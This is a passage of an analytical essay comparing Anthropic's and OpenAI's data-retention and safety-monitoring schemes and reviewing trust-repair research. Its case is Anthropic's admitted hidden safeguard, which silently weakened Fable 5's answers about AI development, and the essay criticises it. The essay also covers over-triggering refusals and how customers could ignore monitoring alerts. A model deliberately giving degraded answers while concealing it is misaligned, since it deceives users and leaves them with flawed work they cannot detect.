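| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud provider for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses this option | The customer, in its own cloud account |
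| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses this option | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record |
| What the lab learns | Its systems scan everything, and its reviewers can read flagged conversations | Its systems scan the traffic, but its staff need not see any content | Its systems scan the traffic, and its staff see the category and severity of an alert |
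| Who reviews flags | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI can act on the alert |
| What exceptions remain | Longer storage of flagged content and of anything the law requires | Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are each opt-in | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, and can withdraw zero retention from particular customers |

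OpenAI and Anthropic still require records for safety monitoring, but their customers now store them. The Stack points out that Anthropic's customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of the technical guide, describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's customers. When a classifier flags an exchange for review or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage. The customer must keep it for at least 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

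Anthropic's system keeps a month of encrypted conversations in the customer's own storage, but CX Today quotes the company as saying that it gives "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". A compliance officer who reads "zero data retention" may not expect those records to exist. The two arrangements may keep the lab's staff equally far from the data, but under the older one there was no record for a thief to steal or a court to demand. A lab that has just upset customers over the meaning of a promise would do better to describe its new promise exactly.

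The designs also give customers more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they must now staff the alert queue themselves. According to Anthropic, many regulated firms wanted their own staff to do the reviewing. A large bank already employs people with the clearance to read privileged files, but a small company may have nobody to spare.

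Giving the customer the flags also has a drawback for safety. It works well against a thief using a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch him, but less well if the people who receive the alert are involved in the misuse or would rather not know. OpenAI still has some protection against this, because it learns the type and severity of the activity and can cut off the account. But it would have to do so without reading the conversation, so it is less likely to notice a mistake by the classifier. The customer can share the content to appeal, so an innocent firm may have to give up some privacy to clear itself.

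### What had arrived by December

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. By late November, OpenAI listed it as an option in its developer documentation, with a separate guide. It also referred customers to an appendix of the technical white paper it had promised for September, so the paper had been published by late November.

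Anthropic's system was further behind, or at least less visible. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated for the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, still stated that the safeguards "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". The company's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes the rollout as under way but does not guarantee access to organisations that apply. Some customers may therefore have had the system by December, but Anthropic had not announced general availability.

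In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible organisations zero data retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal business applications. The company can change or withdraw this arrangement, including in response to misuse. Other customers remained under the 30-day rule.

The temporary arrangement met the customers' immediate need, but it called the original rule into question. Anthropic had described retention as essential in August, and weeks later it was letting some customers use the same models without it. One explanation is that a vetted bank using the model internally is a much smaller risk than the average account, particularly when the real-time classifiers still run and Anthropic can end the arrangement. This seems more likely than that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because it restricted eligibility and kept the 30-day requirement as the default. But it also implies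 that the June rule was broader than necessary, and that Anthropic could have offered the exception at launch.

### What customers still take on trust

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that both designs still give the company's software access to the data, even if they keep employees away from it. To scan a conversation, a program that the lab wrote has to decrypt and read it, wherever it is stored. When the two companies announced their systems, neither had explained in detail how the scanning would work, published an independent audit or disclosed exactly what counts as unsafe.

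The last omission matters because the definition of unsafe activity determines how much the lab learns. If it covers only attempts to build weapons or break into networks, few firms will trigger an alert. If the lab can widen it without notice, customers may end up with monitoring they didn't agree to. Publishing a complete definition would help attackers, but a lab could publish the categories and promise to announce new ones, just as a notice about model switching can name the broad topic.

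Encryption alone doesn't keep chatbot conversations private from the company that runs the chatbot. An encrypted messaging service can't read the messages it carries, because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. But a chatbot has to read a question to answer it, and the company is usually one end of the conversation, as Axios explains in a report on OpenAI's plans for encryption.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads privacy infrastructure work at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technology can give stronger guarantees than policy. He mentions confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there. With both, a customer could confirm that the program reading its conversations returns only an alert category, so it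 would no longer have to rely entirely on the lab's integrity.

Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. A lab has to revise its monitoring program whenever attackers change their methods, and someone has to check each new version, even if the customer verified the last one. Few customers could do this themselves, so most would rely on an auditor.

### Why a changed term can look like a broken promise

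Anthropic had some grounds for saying it had kept its word, because zero data retention still applied to existing models and customers had to turn on storage themselves before they could use the new ones. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes the rule as forcing an exception to contracts businesses already had.

Both descriptions are reasonable. The old promise still covered customers only if they gave up the new models. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, and at that pace a promise that covers only older models soon loses much of its value. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that customers had "come to expect zero retention". Many had probably chosen a supplier, built software and written their own privacy terms assuming the promise would continue.

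Anthropic reports that the firms it consulted generally understood why retention improves security, but that many found retention difficult to accept. Anthropic is an interested party, but its account is plausible because banks monitor their own staff for similar reasons. Customers could be sure of the lab's benevolence and still doubt its integrity, because a good motive doesn't show that its commitments will last. If a serious enough danger justified one change, they may reasonably expect the next danger to justify another.

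A lab's good motive also doesn't release its customers from promises they have made to other people. When a customer adds a company that holds sensitive data, it may have to notify every client, amend contracts and arrange new audits. In a statement that Anthropic published with its announcement, the data company Snowflake called confidentiality a promise it makes to every customer. If Snowflake broke that promise because of a supplier's safety rule, its customers would blame Snowflake.

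A firm that refused to use Fable 5 may not have distrusted Anthropic. The ARC Prize Foundation's questions are useful only while they are secret, so it had reason to avoid any stored copy, even one held by an honest company. Similarly, some firms that returned when Anthropic offered zero retention may have done so because their lawyers now allowed it, in which case their return would be weak evidence of restored trust.

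OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by reserving exceptions in advance. It states in its documentation that it may bar specific customers from using zero data retention with a model, after telling them in writing. It may then store encrypted content on its own systems but exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. If reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead let its staff read content that a classifier has flagged.

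This is more honest than an unconditional promise that the lab might later have to abandon, and it affects fewer customers than a general rule like Anthropic's. But a letter to one firm citing severe risk comes close to an accusation, and an innocent firm may resent it more than a rule that applied to everyone. OpenAI would need to say whether it had seen suspicious activity or was only concerned about the kind of model the firm was using.

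The exceptions also help only customers who have read them. A buyer who remembers the title of OpenAI's August post but not the documentation will be as surprised by a withdrawal as Anthropic's customers were in June. The safest time to describe such an exception is before the customer signs, in the same paragraph as the promise.

### Why consumers got no comparable remedy

Anthropic told its consumer subscribers that the rule left them "unaffected", because it already stored their conversations. OpenAI's new system doesn't cover free or paid consumer plans either, and zero data retention never applied to them. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse.

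The people with the least privacy had never been offered zero retention, so they had no broken promise to complain about. This fits the idea that people judge a restriction partly against what they were led to expect. It also means that the amount of protest is a poor measure of how much privacy a policy takes away. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage may have as much to lose from exposure as a bank does.

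Consumers also have much less bargaining power than the companies Anthropic consulted, which included a quarter of the Fortune 100. Each of those companies could take a large contract elsewhere, while a subscriber who leaves takes away only a monthly fee. Many consumers also want the service to store their conversations so they can return to them, which makes it harder to organise a general demand for zero retention.

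The business schemes would also be hard to apply to individuals for practical reasons. Business customers supply the storage, may manage the encryption keys and have staff to investigate alerts, but most individuals have none of these. Sending alerts to the account holder would be pointless if that person were planning an attack, because there is no employer or security team to step in.

ChatGPT offers consumers temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and aren't used to train models. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to Axios, about as long as the retention period many businesses refused to accept from Anthropic. At the time of that report, OpenAI was considering encrypting these chats.

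A lab could give consumers some of the protection without the customer-controlled storage. Anthropic already records each time a reviewer opens a retained business conversation. If it keeps such a log for consumer conversations, it could tell users afterwards that a person had read theirs, delaying the notice while an investigation was still open. It could also publish how many consumer conversations its staff read each year and how many turned out to be harmless. Attackers wouldn't learn much from either step, and both would help ordinary users judge a practice they can't currently see.

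### When a court orders the storage

In May 2025, the federal court handling The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including temporary chats and conversations that users had erased. OpenAI contested the order, and its obligation to preserve new logs ended that September.

The order's immediate effect on users who had deleted conversations was worse than that of Anthropic's rule, because OpenAI kept what they had asked it to erase. But users could learn little about OpenAI's honesty from the order, since any company would have had to obey it. Anthropic chose its rule, so customers could learn something from it about how the company weighs its commitments against safety.

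The privacy study *Trust violation and repair* (Bansal and Zahedi, 2015) makes a similar distinction between hackers taking customers' data and the company sharing it without permission. A court order resembles hacking because both come from outside the company. Anthropic's rule doesn't closely match either case, because the company made the decision itself but announced it and let customers decline.

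When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats, the company is still responsible for how much data it holds when the order arrives, whether it has told users that a legal demand can override deletion, and how quickly and plainly it explains what has happened. A user who learns from a newspaper that her deleted chats still exist may blame the company for not telling her, even if she accepts that it had to obey the judge.

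OpenAI said that its zero data retention customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. Their protection didn't depend on the company's intentions or on its winning in court. For a law firm or a hospital, this is a strong argument against letting a lab store any record, even one it sincerely promises to delete after 30 days.

The newer designs weaken that protection to an unknown degree, because a record now exists for a month on the customer's servers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain those logs in a suit against the lab. That may depend on whether a judge decides the lab controls the records. OpenAI has an index of them but can't open them alone if the customer manages the keys, which should make it harder to argue that OpenAI controls them. The customer can open them, so a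 court could presumably order the customer to hand them over in a case involving the customer.

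## Choosing what to say after trust is broken

When users accuse a lab of hiding a restriction or breaking a promise, the lab has to respond long before it can show that anything has changed. Anthropic apologised for Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard the day after the model's launch. Other labs might deny the charge, blame circumstances or decline to comment. Researchers have compared these responses for more than twenty years, mostly by asking students to judge strangers. In their experiments, an apology generally helps after a mistake but can be the worst response to a charge of dishonesty.

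### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students on business courses to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter confronted the applicant with an accusation from her last job that she had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Students heard either that she hadn't known the tax rules (a competence violation) or that she had done it on purpose (an integrity violation). She then either admitted it, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The recruiter had no proof either way.

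When the job candidate was accused of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 5.32 on a seven-point scale if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When she was accused of deliberate misreporting, they rated it at 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. Calculated from the published means and spreads, these gaps are large, at about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. Students' willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

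In a pilot study, another 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. The charge of deliberate misreporting cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. The denial recovered about three-quarters of that loss and the apology about a fifth. The comparison is loose because the students in the pilot were different, but it suggests that the apology helped only slightly but did no further harm.

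### Why an apology confirms guilt

Someone who apologises admits fault and says she means to do better. People expect competent colleagues to slip occasionally, so admitting a mistake damages their trust in her very little, and they welcome her intention to improve. Admitting a dishonest act damages trust far more, and the intention to improve counts for less, because people give one dishonest act more weight than later honest ones.

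The earlier example of a user who starts out 80% sure that a lab is honest shows that the effect of a lab's statement depends on what she already knows. Her confidence falls to 29% if she discovers a hidden downgrade, and rises to 88% if she learns that the lab announced it. If she has only heard a rumour that the lab hid a downgrade, and thinks it equally likely that the lab announced it and people missed the notice, her confidence is about 58%, the average of the two. An apology for hiding the downgrade would then lower her confidence to 29%, while a denial that she fully believed would raise it to 88%.

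If she has already read about the hidden downgrade in the lab's own document, she is at 29% before the lab responds. An apology would confirm only what she already knows, and she won't believe a denial. Anthropic was in this position in June 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes the system card's statement that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would have had to contradict its own system card to deny the practice.

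In a second experiment, with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added the result of an investigation. After the interview, students read that the state accountancy board had found the applicant guilty or innocent. When she was found guilty of deliberate misreporting, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had apologised (2.63) or denied it (2.72). But they were much more willing to hire her if she had apologised (4.07 against 2.82). They were about equally willing in both cases to trust her with something important or let her work unwatched. The students seem to have been willing to employ someone who confessed, but under supervision. A lab that apologises for a proven deception might similarly keep some customers who still doubt its honesty.

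Apologising when innocent substantially lowered ratings of integrity. An applicant whom the board cleared of deliberate misreporting scored 5.30 for integrity if she had denied it and only 3.39 if she had apologised. Labs can face a similar choice, because users sometimes suspect them of secretly weakening a model when they haven't. A lab that has checked and found nothing should say so and publish what it checked, even if an apology would calm people down faster.

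Kim and colleagues were troubled that students punished a false denial of dishonesty so lightly and urged managers to reward honesty more. A lab would be unwise to count on similar leniency. Its staff, documents or outside testers could expose the lie, and users could then hold a second deception against it.

### Shifting the blame or declining to comment

Some apologies accept all the blame, while others put part of it on circumstances. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) compared the two in an experiment with 189 college students, reported in *When More Blame is Better than Less*. Accepting full blame worked better after a competence violation, while partly blaming outside causes worked better after an integrity violation. They concluded that proven dishonesty hurts trust so much that even an excuse people are likely to question may be worth offering.

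That conclusion suits a speaker who won't deal with the same audience again. The students judged a filmed scenario once, but a lab's users have months to find out whether an excuse was true. An outside cause is worth mentioning if it is real, as it was when a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

Companies also often refuse to confirm or deny an accusation. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) added this response to the tax interview and showed it to 102 graduate business students. The applicant would not say whether the charge was true, because she thought the details should stay between her and her former firm.

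In their second experiment, 241 undergraduates in Singapore watched news reports about the chief executive of a struggling technology company. He had persuaded his staff to take a pay cut averaging 10% by promising to give up his own stock payment. A newspaper then reported that he had received the stock anyway. In one version of the article he had known all along that he couldn't give it up, and in the other he hadn't understood the terms.

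The table gives the average integrity ratings from these experiments and the two on apology and denial, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Charge | Apology | Denial | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, applicant, no proof | Competence | 5.32 | 4.27 | Not tested |
| | Integrity | 2.73 | 4.39 | Not tested |
| Kim and colleagues, applicant, proven guilty | Competence | 4.60 | 2.62 | Not tested |
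| | Integrity | 2.63 | 2.72 | Not tested |
| Ferrin and colleagues, applicant | Competence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| | Integrity | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Ferrin and colleagues, chief executive | Competence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| | Integrity | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Declining to comment was never the best response. It did the most harm when the executive was accused of incompetence, where it scored 0.88 standard deviations below an apology. Ferrin and colleagues explain this with research suggesting that people believe a claim as they take it in and reject it only later, if something gives them a reason to. A speaker who declines to comment gives them no reason to reject the accusation.

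The executive said he couldn't comment because of legal issues. Students thought this reason was slightly more legitimate than not, but it earned him little trust. AI labs often have similar reasons for silence, such as a lawsuit or the risk that attackers will learn how a filter works. A lab can usually still confirm that a safeguard exists and name the topic it covers, while withholding only the details that would help someone get past it.

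### Trust after deception

People in the experiments above had nothing to lose, but *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) used real money and followed trust over several rounds. Each of 262 students, nearly all aged 19 to 22, began every round with $6. A student could keep the money or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid each student what they had earned in it.

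The fictitious partner returned nothing to every student in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Only the messages differed between students. Half the students received a false written promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds. Before the third round, the partner sent each student an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

When the partner had been selfish but hadn't lied, the promise made students an estimated 58 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round three. The effect shrank to 35, 15 and then 7 points over the next three rounds, because students who had received no promise were learning from the partner's conduct. When the partner had lied earlier, the promise added only about 7 points in round three.

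The lies reduced trust mainly in later rounds. Among students who received no apology or promise, those who had heard the lies were no less likely to pass money in round three than those who hadn't, because hardly anyone trusted the partner by then. As the partner began to return money, the students who hadn't heard lies became more willing to pass it again than those who had. By round six the gap was 36 percentage points, although everyone had seen identical returns. A lab that measured trust only in the week after a scandal could miss this effect.

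Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", a projection from a session of about ninety minutes. Their statistical model estimates a permanent gap of 37 points, but participants did not play long enough to confirm it.

The apology on its own raised passing by about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The partner expressed regret for taking so much but gave no reason, offered no money back and didn't mention the lies. The researchers also tested the apology-only groups later than the rest. Among students who hadn't heard lies, the apology-only group was about 10 points less likely to pass even in the round before the apology. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a promise helps than that an apology doesn't.

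Students saw what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money, which made it easier for trust to recover. A developer who has cancelled her subscription doesn't see how the lab treats its remaining customers, so she may never get the evidence that could change her mind.

### Robots that refuse, fail and apologise

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined something close to a chatbot's refusal. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions it was available again after 30 seconds.

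On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who received no explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who received one, so the explanation did little to limit the initial drop. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation but only to 6.21 without it. The explanation made much less difference on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Scores started just over 70 in both groups and fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it.

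The result suggests that a lab shouldn't judge an explanation by the first angry replies. But the robot had an unusually good reason, and it soon came back to help. A lab that refuses to help a virologist may have an equally good reason but never give her the answer.

Webb and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and tried to repair it with apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None of these fully restored people's trust or their belief in the robot's integrity. Trust may not have had time to recover between violations. Labs could face the same problem if they release new models every few months, each with a new restriction.

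Acknowledging a failure seems to help even when a robot can't say exactly what went wrong. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that froze, put pieces in the wrong place or failed to grip them. They rated it higher when it acknowledged a failure than when it carried on as if nothing had happened. The acknowledgments included an apology, and the fullest ones often came with a correction, so we can't tell from the experiment which part people valued. All the failures were competence violations. Users would probably react worse to a vague admission that something may have gone wrong if they suspected the lab had planned the failure.

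*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research published between 2020 and 2023 on apologies by AI systems. It found mixed effects and few studies that could be compared directly. In one earlier experiment, a robot's apology made people like it again but did less to restore their view of its intelligence. The review lists twelve components of an apology, including taking responsibility, showing an understanding of the harm, explaining what happened, promising to change and repairing the damage.

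Harland and colleagues also treat an apology as information that helps people rely on a system neither too much nor too little. By that standard, a lab's apology can succeed even if it lowers some users' trust. For example, a programmer who learns from the apology that the model may give weak answers about training infrastructure will rightly check those answers.

### When a company speaks

The robots in these studies apologise for their own failures. A chatbot that apologises for switching a user to a weaker model is apologising for a rule it didn't make and can't change. Users may find this polite, but the company has to apologise for its own policy.

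A company is also harder to judge than a person. Customers may not know who made a decision, and spokespeople, engineers and published documents can contradict one another. The experiment with the chief executive comes closest to this situation. The advantage of denying dishonesty over apologizing was much smaller for him (0.44 standard deviations) than for the job applicant (2.03). The difference may be due to his position, the different country or the detailed newspaper report. It may also be due to chance, since each group in the applicant experiment had only about 17 students. The executive's apology was also weak, because he kept the stock.

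*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* tested how 368 participants reacted to an organisation's response to an ethical failure. An apology helped trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame. But it also hurt trust, most plausibly by making the organisation look more responsible for the failure.

A lab's statement reaches people who disagree about what the lab did wrong. The applicant ratings that Kim and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how this affects the choice. Without proof, an apology scored 1.05 points higher than a denial among students who heard about a mistake, and 1.66 points lower among those who heard about dishonesty. If a share *p* of the audience sees dishonesty, the two responses do equally well on average when:

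1.05 × (1 − *p*) = 1.66 × *p*, so *p* ≈ 39%

Denial does better than an apology if more than 39% of the audience sees the act as dishonest. With proof of guilt, that threshold rises to 96%, so an apology does better with almost any audience. These percentages come from students judging an accountant, so they shouldn't guide a lab's decision directly. But they show how strongly published evidence of guilt favours admitting the act, even before considering that a denial would be false.

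It is less clear how the findings apply to customers with a long history with the lab, because the applicant and the students were strangers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which denial could restore cooperation better than admission after longer interactions, while Schweitzer and colleagues suspected that apologies matter more in established relationships. Someone who has built two years of work on one lab's models, a case neither paper tested, might forgive more because she knows the company, or less because she feels betrayed.

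### Anthropic's apology, part by part

Anthropic published its apology in more than one version. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a short statement to Wired and a longer one that the company posted for developers. Goldman quotes a third, which a spokesperson gave to Fortune.

In all three, Anthropic admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The experiments support admitting the practice, since the system card had already proved it. The wording is more debatable, because "tradeoff" presents the hidden safeguard as an error of judgment, while many critics saw it as a deception. In the tax experiments, students reacted very differently to the same false return depending on whether they thought the accountant was ignorant or dishonest, so any company has a motive to describe its act as a mistake.

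Anthropic had some grounds for this description because it had disclosed the safeguard, though only deep in a long document. But it had also deliberately hidden the safeguard from users. It came closer to addressing the critics' complaint when it told developers, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." That sentence states a principle the company had failed to follow and would have made a better opening.

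Anthropic took full responsibility and blamed nobody else. The 2006 experiment suggests that this reduces trust among people who see the breach as dishonest. But the result applies poorly here, because Anthropic had described the safeguard as its own policy and had no plausible outsider to blame. It could have said that attackers forced it to act, but they hadn't forced it to leave ordinary users uninformed.

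The company said it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones and because hidden ones were quicker to launch. The robot studies offer moderate evidence that giving a reason helps repair trust, and this reason was specific enough for outsiders to debate. But it also confirmed that the secrecy was intentional, which may have hardened the view of anyone who already thought the company dishonest.

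The explanation was probably incomplete. Anthropic said it wanted to get the model to users quickly and safely, but a fast launch was also good for business. Goldman reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before. There is no evidence that the filing influenced the safeguard. Still, readers could see a commercial interest in speed, and Anthropic might have seemed more candid if it had mentioned it.

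Expressing regret is the part of the apology with the weakest evidence behind it. In the money game, an apology without a promise or a reason made no clear difference. Saying sorry takes little effort, and leaving it out might have seemed cold. But Anthropic apologised only for "not getting the balance right" and didn't mention how the decision had harmed anyone, such as a developer who had spent launch day debugging weakened code.

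The evidence best supports the remedy, Anthropic's promise to notify users of the switch to a weaker model "every time it happens". In the money game, a promise to change followed by consistent good conduct did more for trust than anything else. How far that result applies depends on whether users thought Anthropic had lied to them. The fictitious partner made false statements directly to each student, while Anthropic published its practice where few users would look. A user who had read about the practice before using the model had little reason to feel deceived and might be reassured quickly, but one who learned of it after a day's work might discount the promise heavily, as the students who had heard lies did.

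Students could also watch the partner keep its word in every round. Anthropic's users can see a notice when one appears, but when none appears, they can't check that there was no hidden weakening. They can therefore only partly rely on the gradual learning that restored trust in the experiment, and outside checks would have to supply the rest. The words "every time" also set a strict standard. If anyone found a single unannounced intervention, Anthropic would have broken an explicit promise, and research on robots suggests that breaking a promise damages trust more than never having made one.

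Anthropic also warned that false positives might rise. No experiment here tested such a warning, but it makes sense because users who expect more mistaken flags are less likely to see them as a new breach of trust. The company had been open about the same problem with biology requests, and its later improvements gave that warning some credibility. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, said publicly that the launch safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

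However, the spokesperson told Fortune that false positives might increase as the company refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats". The explanation for developers points to a more direct cause, that a visible safeguard can't be targeted as narrowly as a hidden one. Someone who read only the Fortune version wouldn't learn that the extra false positives came largely from making the safeguard visible.

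Anthropic didn't offer any help to people who had already received weakened answers. A Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo said that a refusal or an error message would have been fair enough, but that the hidden safeguard amounted to "taking your money and poisoning your code base". The new notices made refusals open, as this user preferred, but didn't identify which earlier code to check. Because Anthropic stored all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, it may have been able to identify at least some of the affected requests.

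The apology also covered only the secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of restriction entirely would be much better. Better wording couldn't have satisfied him, because Anthropic still meant to keep the restriction. But it could have said so and defended the restriction separately, so that nobody read the apology for hiding the restriction as a promise to remove it.

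A statement that followed the evidence more closely might have read:

> Since Tuesday, we have deliberately weakened some of Fable 5's answers about AI development without telling the people who asked. That was our decision, and we were wrong to hide it. We hid it because people can probe a visible filter, and because a hidden one let us launch sooner. From now on, you will see a notice whenever this limit affects an answer. The visible filter has to be broader, so it will stop more harmless requests until we improve it. We still think this limit is necessary and will explain why separately. We are checking our records and will tell customers which earlier answers they should review.

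A company's lawyers would probably object to the first sentence because it gives customers grounds to ask for refunds. Nobody has tested whether its directness would win back more trust than Anthropic's milder wording.

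## Changing the practice and checking whether trust has returned

Any lab can publish an apology, even one that doesn't intend to change. Users who doubt a lab's honesty learn more from actions that a dishonest lab would rarely take, such as opening its records to an outsider. Changing practices, allowing outside checks, paying compensation and accepting penalties are forms of substantive repair, while apologies, explanations and promises are forms of verbal repair.

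### How much a costly act can restore

The user in the earlier example was 80% sure that a lab was honest until she discovered a hidden downgrade, which lowered her confidence to 29% (28.6% before rounding). Suppose the lab now apologises. She thinks an honest lab would do so 90% of the time and a dishonest one 75%, since both want to keep their customers. Her confidence becomes:

(0.286 × 0.90) ÷ (0.286 × 0.90 + 0.714 × 0.75) ≈ 32%

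The lab then hires an outside firm to search its logs for hidden interventions and publish what it finds. She thinks an honest lab would do this 50% of the time and a dishonest one, which has more to hide, only 10%:

(0.324 × 0.50) ÷ (0.324 × 0.50 + 0.676 × 0.10) ≈ 71%

If the lab then announces one downgrade, her confidence rises to 82%. After the apology alone, she would have needed to see four announced downgrades to become that confident.

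The inspection persuades her because she thinks an honest lab is five times as likely as a dishonest one to order it. Expense alone would not persuade her. A free month for every subscriber might cost more than the inspection, but a dishonest lab could offer it just as readily. Outside pressure weakens the evidence. If pressure from angry customers would lead 90% of honest labs and 40% of dishonest ones to order an inspection, her confidence that the lab is honest rises only to 52%. If a government orders the inspection, every lab complies and her confidence stays at 32%.

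Economists use the term "hostage" for a pledge that someone forfeits by cheating. Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, explains that a hostage can promote trust by making cheating less attractive, by compensating the victim if the other party cheats anyway, and by revealing something about the person who offers it. The example above covers only the last. A lab would get some benefit from all three if it promised to refund a year's fees to any customer whose answers it had secretly weakened.

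### Volunteering for inspection

Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, tested whether it matters that a company volunteers to be inspected and penalized. They gave 198 students at four Japanese universities a real newspaper report that a well-known instrument maker had recalled 1,073 electric pianos because they might give people a shock. The students then read that academics and consumer representatives could inspect the factory on demand and publish the results, and that the company would close the factory if these inspectors caught its managers deceiving anyone.

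Half the students read that the company had offered these terms, and the other half read that it had accepted them after the government and consumer groups demanded them. In both versions the inspectors found nothing wrong and disbanded. Students rated the company's motives, including its honesty and its care for customers, at 3.81 on a five-point scale if it had volunteered and 2.77 if it had not. They also rated its ability higher if it had volunteered (3.54 against 2.94). The inspections were over, so the threat of closure can't explain the difference.

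A second experiment, with 313 students, measured how much of the lost trust came back. Students rated a fast food chain before and after reading that it had used chicken from Thailand, where bird flu had broken out. Ratings of the chain's motives fell by 0.86 points among students who read nothing about inspections and by 0.70 among those who read that inspections had been imposed on it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratings fell by only 0.02 among students who read that the chain had volunteered for inspections.

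The third experiment used real money. Each of 44 students could pass up to 500 yen to a partner, who would triple it in another room and then either come back to share the total or leave with all of it. The partner left a wallet and phone behind as security, either by choice or because the experimenter asked. Students passed about the same amount in both cases. The experimenter then pretended there had been a mistake and restarted the game without the security. Students now passed more than before to a partner who had volunteered it and less than before to one who had been asked for it.

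In the first two experiments, students who already liked the company reacted most strongly to whether it had acted voluntarily. A lab's most loyal customers may therefore care most about whether it acted before anyone forced it to.

These results may be too optimistic for a lab accused of deception. The piano recall involved a product fault and the chicken case a supply problem, so neither was a clear integrity violation. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) examined situations closer to betrayal. A University of Southern California press release, *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), describes its four experiments, run in the United States and Singapore. Two used a game in which a virtual partner kept all the money the players had earned together. The other two used a story much like the earlier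 one about a chief executive who broke his promise to share in his staff's pay cut.

The researchers compared penance, in which the violator accepts a penalty, with regulation, which limits what the violator can do in future. Penance, regulation and apologies all restored trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance. People found these signs less informative after a lapse of integrity than after a lapse of competence. A lab should therefore expect even a burdensome remedy to restore less trust when it is accused of dishonesty than when it is accused of incompetence.

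*Regaining trust after a transgression* reports that preventive measures and promises of money sometimes restored less trust than a convincing apology. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, warned that compensation works less well if people see it "just as a payoff". This fits the Bayesian example, because someone who thinks a lab is buying silence will expect a dishonest lab to pay too. The findings also suggest that a lab that changes its practice should still apologize, so that people know how to interpret the change.

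### Matching the remedy to the complaint

A remedy also has to address the cause of the breach. In two experiments, *A cognitive process model of trust repair* found evidence that victims first come to believe the cause is unlikely to recur, then judge the other party to be fairer, and then trust it more. This held for extensive apologies, compensation and structural changes.

In *Trust Repair after an Organization-Level Failure*, Gillespie and Dietz (2009) distinguish remedies that constrain bad conduct from those that display good conduct. They propose that displays work better after a failure of ability and constraints work better after a failure of integrity, because people give less weight to a display of honesty than to a display of skill. They were writing about employees' trust in their employer and did not test the idea, but the reasoning applies fairly well to customers.

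On this view, the large cut in biology false positives helps with users who thought Anthropic's filter was clumsy but does little for those who resented the hidden safeguard. To regain the trust of users who resented it, the company needs to limit its own power to hide things, and a visible notice does that only in part.

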